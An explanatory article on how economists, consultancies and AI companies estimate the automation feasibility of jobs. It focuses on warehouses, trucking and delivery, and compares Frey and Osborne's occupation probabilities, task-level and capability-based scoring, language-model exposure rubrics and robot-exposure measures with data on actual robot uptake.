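# Automation feasibility estimates by sector, and why warehouses and logistics automate less than they could

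## What a feasibility estimate says, and how a warehouse works

An automation feasibility estimate is a figure for how much of the work in an occupation or industry existing machines could do. Economists, consultancies and AI companies usually produce these estimates by judging occupations or tasks one by one and adding up the results. Warehousing and transport tend to score high. McKinsey's *Automation in logistics*, an article from the late 2010s, cites a ranking by the consultancy's research institute that puts transportation and warehousing third among all sectors for automation potential. It also reports that most logistics companies were holding back from buying the machines.

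*What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, estimates that robots can perform about three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot is cost-competitive when it can do a task for no more than the full cost of the workers who do it now. Neither percentage measures actual robot use, and one can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other because the first is a share of physical tasks and the second is a share of all job tasks.

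### Four separate questions

Many trailers and shipping containers arrive at warehouses floor-loaded, with boxes stacked directly on the floor instead of on pallets, so somebody has to lift out each box. Boston Dynamics, a US robot maker, sells a robot called Stretch for this job. It has an arm with a vacuum gripper, mounted on a mobile base the size of a pallet. One can ask whether such a machine can do the task, whether it would pay for itself, whether the law and the people concerned allow it, and how much of the work it actually does. People who argue about automation often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

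Technical feasibility is the share of tasks or working hours that existing machines could do under stated conditions, whatever the cost. For example, Boston Dynamics' brochure *Stretch* (2026) lists a rate of 600 to 800 cases an hour for its trailer-unloading robot, for up to two shifts, with no need to program box sizes in advance. It also restricts the robot to rectangular cardboard boxes with taped or glued flaps, weighing at most 23 kg, with sides between 15 and 91 cm. The robot needs a telescopic conveyor, a belt that extends into the trailer, and a person has to drive it to the next dock door when the trailer is empty. One assessor could fairly rate trailer unloading as feasible because the robot can handle ordinary cartons, while another scoring the same database entry may have to rate it as infeasible because the robot can't handle everything that arrives.

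Whether the robot would pay for itself depends partly on how fast people unload, and estimates of that vary. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage reposted by Human Progress, put one Stretch robot at a DHL warehouse in Columbus, Ohio, at around 580 cases an hour, almost twice the human rate, which implies roughly 300 an hour for a person. Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics* gives the robot 700 an hour but notes that a person may be faster for the first hour, before tiring. McKinsey's figure for one employee in a parcel hub is 700 to 1,000 items an hour. The figures may all be correct for different freight and different parts of a shift, but a buyer who assumes 300 and a buyer who assumes 800 could reach opposite conclusions about the same machine. Volume also matters, because a site that receives one container a day pays for a robot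 that is idle most of the time.

Permission and acceptance are fairly easy to get for unloading robots. The robot works inside a trailer on private premises, and Boston Dynamics declares that it conforms to the European Union's directives on machinery, electromagnetic compatibility and radio equipment. Few workers want to defend the job, which involves heavy lifting in a container that can be very hot or very cold. A DHL operations director reports in the brochure that injuries and staff turnover have fallen. This is a customer's testimonial in sales material, but it fits what is known about the work. Permission and acceptance are much harder to get for driverless trucks, which share public roads with people who never agreed to their presence.

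Uptake is the automation actually in use, counted in firms, sites, machines or working hours. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 cases a week across North America and Europe, for customers that include DHL, Gap and Maersk. Unloading that many by hand at 300 cases an hour would take about 2,700 hours, or a full working week for some 67 people. At 1,000 cases an hour, it would take 20 people a week. Workers also do other things between trailers, so the robots affect more jobs than that, but still few compared with the nearly three million people employed to move freight and stock by hand in the United States alone.

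The same figure suggests that the robots are running well below capacity. One machine unloading 700 cases an hour for two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, would unload 56,000 cases a week, so about 14 machines could handle the weekly total. DHL alone had ten in June 2025, according to Automated Warehouse, and planned to have twenty by the end of the year.

Announcements are weaker evidence of uptake than counts of boxes moved, because an agreement or plan doesn't show that robots are doing the work. DHL signed an agreement for 1,000 more Boston Dynamics robots in May 2025, a month before that count of ten. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), GXO aims to put up to 1,000 human-shaped robots in its warehouses over four years, subject to successful trials. GXO is a third-party logistics firm, which runs warehousing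 or transport for other companies under contracts of limited length.

The uptake gap is the share of work that machines could technically do minus the share they actually do, measured in the same unit. For trailers, it could be the percentage of all incoming boxes that robots could unload minus the percentage they do unload. If robots unloaded 50 million boxes, calculating the second percentage also requires a count of the boxes that people unloaded.

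### Occupations, tasks and abilities

Most estimates start from a database of jobs rather than a machine's specification. The usual one is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. It describes work in three units that matter here.

An occupation is a group of jobs with broadly the same duties. O*NET has 1,016 occupational titles and holds data on 923 of them, which together represent more than 55,000 jobs. A task is a short statement of something workers in one occupation do, and O*NET lists more than 19,000. It links them to over 2,000 detailed work activities, then groups those into 325 intermediate and 41 generalized ones. Because the detailed activities recur across occupations, a researcher can score one such as "Move materials, equipment, or supplies" once and reuse the score. An ability is a lasting attribute of the worker, such as static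 strength or manual dexterity. O*NET rates 52 abilities for 910 occupations on two scales, the ability's importance to the job and the level the job requires.

A feasibility estimate depends on whether it compares abilities or scores tasks. Stretch has strength and stamina, but its vacuum gripper has almost no equivalent of manual dexterity. An estimator who compares abilities would mark the robot down for this, although it unloads boxes well without fingers. Scoring tasks avoids that mistake but leads to a different one, which the profile of the unloader's occupation illustrates.

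O*NET's *Laborers and Freight, Stock, and Material Movers, Hand* occupation covered 2,988,900 employees in 2024, with median pay of $18.72 an hour. Of its 14 listed tasks, the closest to unloading a trailer is moving freight, stock or other materials to and from storage areas, loading docks, vehicles, ships or containers, by hand or with equipment. Stretch does only a small part of that task, so giving it full credit would also credit it with moving cargo to and from ships. The other 13 tasks include sorting cargo, bracing loads against shifting, recording how many units have moved, repacking damaged containers and inspecting products for leaks.

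The profile also averages very different workplaces, because the occupation includes every manual labourer whom no other category covers. In O*NET's survey, 76% of respondents reported working outdoors in all weather every day, which is unlikely to be true of someone who packs online orders.

O*NET also collects data on how often people perform each task. Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi (2026), in *Estimating the task content of work*, set out the procedure and a way to use the results. Workers first answer whether a task is relevant to their job. Those who answer yes then choose one of seven frequencies, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Bouquet and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, convert the seven answers into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 occurrences a year. The expected number of occurrences for an average worker is then

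R × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₇F₇),

where R is the share of workers who call the task relevant, each F is the share of those workers who chose a given frequency, and each w is the matching number of occurrences. Suppose that 90% of workers call a task relevant, and that half of these do it daily and half hourly. The result is 0.9 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 2,080), or 1,053 times a year. The survey question concerns occurrences and not minutes. Lifting one box and inspecting a whole delivery each count once, so anyone who wants an estimate in working hours has to add an assumption about how long each task lasts.

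### Why a sector is a mixture

One occupation can span many industries, because occupations are defined by what people do and industries by what employers sell. O*NET's *Industries* listing, which groups hand movers with the much smaller occupation of recycling workers, places 33% of the combined group in transportation and warehousing, 17% in administrative and support services, 14% each in manufacturing and wholesale trade, and 11% in retail. The administrative category includes temporary-staffing agencies, so a picker whom an agency sends to a warehouse may not appear in the warehousing figures.

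A logistics company employs drivers, dispatchers, mechanics, clerks and managers as well as hand movers. An industry's sector figure is therefore an average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people the industry employs in each. If the share of drivers rises, the sector figure changes even if no machine has improved.

### From the dock door to the outbound truck

Goods pass through a warehouse in roughly the same order everywhere: receiving, storage, picking, packing, sorting and loading. Warehouse automation includes more than robots, which Anthropic defines as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. For example, plain conveyor belts have replaced a great deal of carrying, even though they have no sensors.

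IEBIS's textbook account, *Warehouse Functions and Flows*, describes receiving as a series of tasks. Workers unload the goods, count them, compare them with the supplier's packing list and the purchase order, and record them in the warehouse management system, the software that tracks stock. Mistakes here carry through to every later step. A robot can take over the unloading. According to The Robot Report, DHL's Stretch robots set boxes on a conveyor that carries them to employees for processing. Stretch can also help automate some of the checking by placing boxes with their labels facing the same way, so that cameras further along can scan each barcode. Companies have also begun to link machines. Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (2026) covers a deployment in which Pickle Robot's unloaders feed stacking robots from Ambi Robotics, and packages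 travel from the trailer through receiving without a break. People still deal with damaged goods, wrong deliveries and anything that does not come in a box.

Warehouses have long used automated storage and retrieval systems, which are dense blocks of racking that shuttles, carousels or robotic cranes fill and empty, as Electronics360's *Future proofing warehousing operations with robotics* explains. Mobile robots are more flexible. Inbound Logistics' *Warehouse Robotics Unlock Efficiencies* traces them to Mick Mountz, who had worked at the online retailer Webvan and blamed its failure on inflexible warehouse systems and high order costs. The company he co-founded, later named Kiva Systems, built robots that carry small shelves between the storage area and picking stations. Bouquet and colleagues note that such systems have taken over retrieval work from forklift and pallet operators. People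 still look after the robots and, in many of these buildings, place incoming items on the shelves.

Picking means collecting the items for each order, either as whole cartons or as single pieces from an opened one. When the shelf comes to the picker, the picker no longer has to walk but still has to reach for and grasp the items. Picking arms, which combine a camera with a gripper or suction cup, can do part of that work, and McKinsey judged automation best suited to fast-selling items. But a large retailer's stock varies widely and includes soft, transparent, tangled and fragile items. Even at the highly automated site in Supply Chain Dive's *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, employees do the picking, and floor monitors restart stalled mobile robots and clear obstructions from their path. A stalled robot is an example of an exception, which is an item or event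 that a machine cannot handle and passes to a person. According to Bouquet and colleagues, the sector still relies most on people for picking, sorting and exception handling.

Packing is partly automated. At the Amazon site, one machine measures each item and applies the amount of wrapping it needs, while other orders go to manual stations. Automated paths carry single-item and multi-item orders to different packing areas.

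Sorting parcels by destination is the step machines handle best. A conveyor carries each parcel past a scanner, and a diverter pushes it down the right chute. McKinsey called sorting the most obvious candidate for automation in a parcel hub and considered unloading and loading more complicated, especially with plastic bags. Unloading robots have improved a lot since then, but the 2026 specification for one of them, Stretch, still doesn't include bags.

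Loading is harder than unloading because the robot has to stack parcels that arrive in no convenient order so that they hold up in transit. McKinsey gives the example of a 50-pound sack of dog food landing on a small box of toys. FedEx has been testing robotic truck loading with Dexterity at one facility since 2023, according to the Wall Street Journal, but in most warehouses people still load the outbound trailers. People also handle returns. They have to open whatever bag the customer used, check the item for signs of use, such as whether shoes have been worn, and decide where it goes next.

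### Trucking, parcel delivery and ports

Outside the warehouse, much of the work is navigation, which robots do comparatively well. Rivière and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, find that autonomous navigation is in commercial use, with robots delivering food in multiple cities, while most of the industrial and household tasks they reviewed are not. But truck drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with staff at the dock, and parcel couriers spend much of the day on foot between the van and the door. McKinsey reports that DHL has almost 100 automated delivery bases in Germany, which cut the sorting that couriers did by hand before setting out. At the most automated container ports, driverless vehicles and stacking cranes carry containers between the quay and the yard, but dockworkers still fasten and release the lashings that hold containers on deck.

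## Scoring occupations and tasks for automation

Anyone estimating how much work could be automated has to choose what to score, who scores it, which technology to assume, how far ahead to look, and what counts as "high risk". These choices can affect the estimate as much as any judgement about what machines can do. In 2013, two Oxford researchers put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. Three years later, another team applied their scores to individual workers instead of whole occupations and arrived at 9%.

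### The scorer's choices

An estimate of automation feasibility can score occupations, tasks or abilities. Suppose a freight mover spends 90% of a shift carrying cartons, which a machine can do, and 10% repacking damaged ones, which it can't. An estimator who scores the whole occupation would correctly say that machines can't do it, while one who scores tasks and weights them by time would correctly get 90%.

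*What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses AI experts' ratings of roughly 100 skills and abilities, along with O*NET data on which occupations require them. This method can cover the whole economy with one set of ratings. Its drawback is that a machine may do a job without the abilities a person needs for it, as Stretch illustrates.

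The scorers are usually specialists in machine learning or robotics, who know what machines can do but may know little about a job beyond its written description. Workers who know the job rarely know what the machines can do. Since 2023 researchers have also used language models as scorers, which makes it easy to rate every task in O*NET but doesn't ensure that the ratings are right.

"Existing technology" can mean a product on sale, a prototype that has worked in a laboratory, or a machine that engineers could build from known parts. The scorer also has to decide whether to assume the employer can rearrange the work to suit the machine. Some estimates include a time horizon, while others describe only what is possible today.

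Finally, a cut-off is used to convert the scores into a total number of workers at high risk. If high risk begins at 0.7, the total includes everyone in an occupation scoring 0.71 but no one in an occupation scoring 0.69.

### Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne (2013) produced the 47% figure in *The Future of Employment*. They set out to measure how far computer-controlled equipment could take over existing US jobs, based on technical capability alone.

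Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand. Working with a group of machine learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read O*NET's task lists and job descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do each job, assuming enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, with some simplification if necessary, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Of the 70, 37 received a 1, including forklift operators, delivery drivers and couriers. Managers of transport, storage and distribution received a 0. The 70 did not include hand packers, order fillers or freight movers.

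They then looked for measurable features that might explain the labels. They had identified three engineering bottlenecks, meaning kinds of work that machines were likely to find difficult for another decade or two, and chose nine O*NET variables to represent them:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
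- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

For eight of the nine variables, they used O*NET's rating of the level a job requires. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high. The ninth variable measures how often a job involves working in cramped spaces.

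The next step was to predict labels for the other 632 occupations with a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that infers the label of a new case from the labels of similar cases. Each occupation is a point with nine coordinates, one for each variable. The method gives every point a hidden score *f*, which can be any positive or negative number, and assumes that points close together have similar scores. The hidden score tends to be high near occupations with a 1 and low near those with a 0. A formula then converts it into a probability:

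P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

A hidden score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. For an occupation unlike any of the 70 labelled ones, the score returns to 0 and the probability to 0.5, so a probability near 0.5 can mean that the labels provide little information about that kind of job. Unlike a standard logistic regression, the method can also represent cases where one variable matters only when another is high enough.

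To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 occupations, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeated this 100 times. It scored 0.894 on area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier would rank them in the right order about 89% of the time. A linear model scored 0.827. The test shows that the hand labels follow a pattern in the nine variables, but it can't show that they are correct, because it compares the predictions with other labels by the same people.

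Frey and Osborne sorted the 702 occupations into low risk (below 0.3), medium risk and high risk (above 0.7). In 2010, the high-risk group held 47% of US employment, the medium group 19% and the low group 33%. They wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

### What the appendix gives for logistics

The paper's appendix lists all 702 probabilities. The following are the main ones for warehouses, trucking and delivery.

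| Occupation | Hand label | Probability | Risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logisticians | None | 0.012 | Low |
| Hand packers and packagers | None | 0.38 | Medium |
| Transport, storage and distribution managers | 0 | 0.59 | Medium |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | None | 0.64 | Medium |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 1 | 0.69 | Medium |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | None | 0.79 | High |
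| Hand movers of freight, stock and materials | None | 0.85 | High |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 1 | 0.93 | High |
| Couriers and messengers | 1 | 0.94 | High |
| Shipping, receiving and traffic clerks | None | 0.98 | High |

The 0.85 for freight movers is the estimated probability that the occupation as a whole is automatable, given how the researchers labelled other occupations. It doesn't mean that machines could do 85% of their work or that 85% of them would lose their jobs.

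A small difference in probability can decide whether an occupation is counted in the 47%. The researchers had labelled delivery drivers as fully automatable, but the classifier allows for the possibility that hand labels may be wrong, and it lowered the job's probability to 0.69, about one hundredth below the cut-off. Order fillers, who do much of the picking in a warehouse, miss the cut-off by a little more.

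Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the total with different cut-offs. Using slightly different employment data, which excluded the self-employed, they got 48% at the original cut-off of 0.7, 64% at 0.5 and 31% at 0.9. The method provides no basis for choosing among these cut-offs.

Coelli and Borland also questioned the hand labels. Accountants and auditors received a 1, for example, although O*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers, advising on systems and conferring with company officials. They suspected that the machine learning researchers knew too little about such jobs and might overrate the effects of their own field, as specialists in other fields do. They also objected to the assumption that data would be available, because many of these workers spend part of their time gathering it.

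Another of Coelli and Borland's findings matters more for warehouses. Predicted automation probabilities rise with finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working conditions, whereas they should fall with dexterity if it holds back automation. Frey and Osborne's own averages show the same pattern, with a manual dexterity score of 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. This is probably because jobs that require a lot of dexterity often require little negotiation or originality, and those two variables dominate the prediction.

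The overall pattern gives little support for attributing the hand packers' low score to finger dexterity. Yet grasping varied items is one of the main obstacles to automating picking and packing. A scoring method that barely reflects this obstacle is a poor guide to how forklift operators and pickers differ, however well it performs across the economy.

Frey and Osborne did acknowledge in their text that robots could not yet match people at handling irregular objects, were unreliable over thousands of repetitions a day, and had difficulty recovering from mistakes such as dropping an object. They added that employers can sometimes avoid a problem by redesigning the work. Kiva, for example, put barcode stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could locate themselves without recognising their surroundings. Frey and Osborne were more confident about vehicles. In 2013 they described forklifts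 and cargo-handling vehicles as "imminently automatable", citing better sensors, detailed road maps and advances in autonomous navigation.

### Scoring individual workers

In the best-known reply, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face interaction. For retail salespeople, with a probability of 0.92, the share is 4%.

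Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks workers what they do in their jobs. The US data recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities. The researchers gave every worker all the matching values and fitted a regression that predicted them from the worker's tasks and other characteristics. They then put more weight on the values closest to the prediction, refitted the regression, and repeated both steps until the weights settled. This gave each worker a separate score. Only 9% of US workers scored 0.7 or more. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

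A small example shows how differences between workers can lower the headline. Take an invented occupation of 100 freight movers with a score of 0.75. The occupation is above the cut-off, so all 100 count as being at high risk. Now suppose that 40 of them do nothing but move cartons and score 0.90, while the other 60 also deal with truck drivers and customers and score 0.65. The average is still

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75,

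but only 40 workers are above the cut-off. The high-risk share has fallen from 100% to 40% without any change in what machines can do.

Variation inside occupations can also raise the high-risk share. If the occupation's score were 0.60, with 40 workers at 0.75 and 60 at 0.50, the share would rise from zero to 40%. Variation lowers the overall share only when more workers drop below the cut-off than rise above it, which is likely where much of the workforce starts above it.

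Coelli and Borland doubted that this variation explains most of the fall from 47% to 9%. They attributed the fall mainly to the survey's broad occupational groups, which hide differences between occupations. In the table above, hand packers score 0.38 and US freight movers 0.85. The international classification puts hand packers and freight handlers, the counterpart of freight movers, in the same broad group of labourers. With equal numbers of each, scoring the occupations separately would put half of the workers at high risk. A model that can't distinguish them would give everyone the average, about 0.62, and put nobody at high risk. This would happen even if everyone within each occupation did identical work.

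Osborne and Frey, the original authors, objected in *Automation and the future of work* (2018) that the regression used sex, education, age and income as well as tasks, so a taxi driver with a doctorate would appear safer from self-driving cars than a colleague without one. They doubted that truck drivers' tasks differ enough to account for the gap. They also argued that even where tasks do differ, companies can simplify the work to suit the machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all of them in rich countries ended up using tractors.

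The objection about personal characteristics is strong, since a worker's degree doesn't make a warehouse task harder to automate. The argument about similar tasks is more convincing for long-distance drivers than for hand movers, a very mixed category in the US. A job that involves face-to-face interaction doesn't necessarily require it. For example, a forklift driver may talk to colleagues all day just because they are nearby.

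Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, kept the focus on individual workers but used finer occupational categories and variables closer to the original bottlenecks. According to a conference presentation by Quintini (2019), they estimated the relationship on the Canadian part of the survey, which has detailed occupation codes, and used it to predict scores in other countries. Across the 32 countries covered, 14% of jobs, or more than 66 million, had a probability of automation above 0.7, and another 32% were between 0.5 and 0.7 (IZA World of Labor, 2018).

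Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would raise the OECD study's headline figure from 14% to 46%. The choice of cut-off affects this study even more than Frey and Osborne's, because most of its scores are in the middle of the scale, while theirs bunch at the two ends. Coelli and Borland attributed the bunching largely to the statistical model and the nearly even split of hand labels. Frey and Osborne thought it reflected justified confidence, because their classifier had correctly predicted most of the withheld labels.

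The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) also ranks logistics occupations high. Of 38 occupational groups ranked by their share of high-risk jobs, the group of labourers that includes transport workers is fifth, and drivers and mobile plant operators are sixth. This is only limited support for the earlier scores, because all three studies ultimately depend on the same 70 hand labels.

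### Scoring activities by the capabilities they need

For *A Future That Works* (2017), the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 work activities. Its researchers assessed each activity against 18 capabilities, including sensory perception, logical reasoning, understanding language, recognising emotions, fine motor skills and navigation. They judged whether the activity needed each capability and, if so, whether at a below-average, average or top-quartile human level. They then compared these requirements with what existing technology had demonstrated.

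An activity requires all its capabilities at once, so lacking just one can prevent a machine from doing it. Placing an item from a mixed bin into a box takes perception, planning and fine motor skills, and a machine with excellent perception still fails if it can't grasp the item. Treating each capability as a requirement describes warehouse work better than a weighted mixture of nine variables does, because strength in one capability can't make up for weakness in another.

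Researchers convert task scores into a share of working time by weighting each task by the hours spent on it. Suppose a warehouse worker spends 50% of the time carrying goods, 30% picking mixed items and 20% recording stock. If machines can carry and record but can't pick, 70% of the hours are technically automatable, although the occupation as a whole is not.

In 2017, McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate about half of the time people spend working worldwide, but fewer than 5% of occupations completely. These figures come from the same scores but can leave opposite impressions when quoted separately.

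*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), which gives McKinsey's more recent estimate, puts the technically automatable share of US working hours at about 57%. It uses "agents" for all machines that automate non-physical work and "robots" for all those that automate physical work, whether or not they use AI. A conveyor could count as a robot under this definition, which is much wider than Anthropic's. The 57% covers office work as well as physical work, so it can't be applied directly to a warehouse. It also can't be compared with the worldwide figure from 2017 to measure technical progress, because the two cover different workforces.

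Yee and colleagues describe the figure as technical potential, not a forecast of job losses, and think adoption may take decades. They also consider whole workflows, because automating one activity often changes those around it. For instance, a warehouse that installs an unloading robot has to organise the flow of boxes at the other end of the conveyor.

### The exposure rubric for language models

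Much of the work on AI and jobs since 2023 follows a scoring guide for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues introduced it in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without lowering the quality of the result. The answer puts each O*NET task into one of three main categories:

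- **E0, no exposure:** the model does not save that much time, or the quality suffers.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model alone is enough.
- **E2, exposure with additional software:** the model would be enough if developers built suitable tools around it, for example to search a company's records.

Human annotators and the language model GPT-4 both applied the guide. The researchers then calculated three scores for each occupation. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, the highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally, and the middle one gives E2 tasks half weight:

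exposure = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks.

A shipping clerk might have ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. The clerk's three scores would be 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The difference between 0.3 and 0.7 depends entirely on software that may not exist yet.

Using the middle score, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. This measure counts both replacement and assistance as exposure. A clerk who writes shipping documents in half the time might handle twice as many shipments or be left with half as much work.

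Lifting a carton gets an E0 because a text-producing model doesn't save a freight mover any time. Hand movers therefore score low for exposure to language models. They score high in Frey and Osborne's study, but the two results are compatible because they concern different machines. Anyone who uses a general "AI exposure" score for a warehouse should first check whether it accounts for robots, as Anthropic's robot-specific study does. The 2023 scores are also dated, since the scorers had that year's language models in mind.

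### What happened to the jobs

By 2019, Coelli and Borland could make a first comparison of Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in employment. They calculated how much US employment had changed between 2013 and 2018 in 701 of the 702 occupations. They then used regressions that gave larger occupations more weight to test whether occupations with higher probabilities had grown more slowly. They expected the probabilities only to help explain which occupations grew faster than others, not to match job losses.

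On its own, the probability of automation predicted employment growth, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew about 6.6 percentage points less over the five years than one with a probability of 0, a statistically significant difference. When Coelli and Borland compared the high-risk group as a whole with all other occupations, the difference was about 3.5 points and could easily have been chance. Employment in the high-risk group grew by roughly 7%.

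Coelli and Borland next added to the regression an older classification, proposed in 2003 by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. It divides jobs into routine and non-routine, and into manual and cognitive. The effect of the probability shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the categories remained significant. An index of how routine an occupation's tasks are had much the same effect. They concluded that the probabilities added nothing to what the simpler classification explained.

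The slow growth was mostly in routine cognitive jobs, such as filing and data entry, which grew by around 1%. The other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Forklift operators, delivery drivers and couriers belong to the routine manual group, which shows no sign of decline over these years, even though several of its occupations have high automation probabilities.

The OECD, by contrast, called its own scores good predictors of later employment growth. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. Employment of drivers and of the labourers' group that includes transport workers grew by less than the 12% average. But this comparison doesn't account for routine work, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities also looked informative until Coelli and Borland accounted for it.

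Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 paper that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, and they listed wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. In 2018 they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address pace. But the paper had suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with machines likely to replace high-probability occupations "relatively soon", so readers had some reason to take the 47% for a forecast.

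Five years of employment data can't show whether the technical scores were right. A score can be correct even if employment doesn't fall, because a machine that could do the job may cost too much. Employment can also grow while machines take over part of the work. In parcel delivery, this would happen if the number of parcels rose faster than the number each driver could deliver. To find out how much work machines have taken over, researchers have to count the machines or measure the work they do.

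## Scoring physical work against what robots can do

Exposure scores built for language models tend to be low for warehouse and driving jobs. In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced four categories of AI exposure for occupations, from low to very high, along with data from five outside measures. Nordqvist (2026) warns in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that low exposure does not make a job immune, because software can take over its paperwork and planning long before a robot can do its physical work.

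*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) uses ratings that Matthias Mertens and colleagues collected from workers, and multiplies two shares for each broad family of jobs. The first is the share of tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. The second is the share of the model's answers on those tasks that experienced workers rated at least minimally sufficient. The product ranges from 12% of tasks in construction and extraction to 52% in computing and mathematics. Nearly all of that spread comes from the first share, which varies by a factor of five, while the second stays between 50% and 69%. A low figure for a manual job therefore mostly means that little of the work consists of text.

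Earlier measures of exposure to robots used patent text or counts of installed robots. Patents mostly describe the programmed factory robots of past decades, and installation counts show where robots are already in use. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 score physical work against a wider range of robots. Sartor and colleagues compare what robots do with the abilities a job requires, while Anthropic grades the job's tasks.

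### Matching robot capabilities to human abilities

Sartor and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University began by running 78 academic, industry and standards documents through Google's Gemini model and merging the results into a list of 16 robot capabilities. Four concern manipulation: grasping, fine in-hand movements, tool use, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. The others include moving over ground, planning a path, seeing, sensing touch, reasoning about a task and coordinating with other robots.

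They then paired each capability with each of O*NET's 52 abilities and had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate how closely the two are related in each of the 832 pairs. A rating of 0 means no functional connection, and 4 means that using the capability directly and centrally involves the ability. They prompted the model to assume that the robot has the capability, and to disregard cost, reliability and whether today's machines could do it. The model rated every pair five times from each of four viewpoints: a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a workplace safety inspector. They averaged the 20 ratings and divided by 4 to get a relatedness score between 0 and 1.

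R is the sum of an ability's relatedness to all 16 capabilities, and can range from 0 to 16. Spatial orientation, the ability to know where you are relative to your surroundings, has the highest R at 11.75. Manual dexterity has 7.00, static strength 3.51, stamina 2.08 and written expression 0.31.

The last step combines these totals with O*NET's ratings of how important each ability is to an occupation (I, from 1 to 5) and what level of it the occupation requires (L, from 0 to 7). Each ability gets a weight,

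w = (I / 5) × (L / 7),

and the occupation's raw score is the weighted average of the totals:

raw score = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₅₂R₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂).

The example below shows how this works for two abilities. The totals, 7.00 for manual dexterity and 1.54 for oral expression, are real, but the importance and level ratings are invented.

| Job | Ability | Importance | Level | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
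| Packer | Manual dexterity | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.40 |
| Packer | Oral expression | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Dispatcher | Manual dexterity | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| Dispatcher | Oral expression | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.40 |

The packer's raw score is (0.40 × 7.00 + 0.10 × 1.54) / 0.50, or 5.91. The dispatcher's is (0.10 × 7.00 + 0.40 × 1.54) / 0.50, or 2.63.

Finally, Sartor and colleagues standardise the scores by subtracting the average across all occupations and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the average were 4.3 and the standard deviation 0.8, the packer would score +2.0 and the dispatcher −2.1. The real scores range from −2.38 to +2.11.

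Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, only the mix of abilities affects the score. Doubling the level of both abilities required for the packer's job would leave the score at 5.91, but doubling the level of manual dexterity alone would raise it to 6.39. A job that requires more manual dexterity therefore looks more exposed to robots, although robots lack that ability. Frey and Osborne's probabilities had the same defect for a different reason. Here it arises because the language model was asked whether a capability involves an ability, not whether any robot has enough of it.

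### Where logistics jobs come in the ranking

Sartor and colleagues scored 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators rank first, industrial truck and tractor operators (the group that includes forklift drivers) sixth, and heavy truck drivers seventh. University and college teachers fill most of the bottom 20 places, along with telemarketers.

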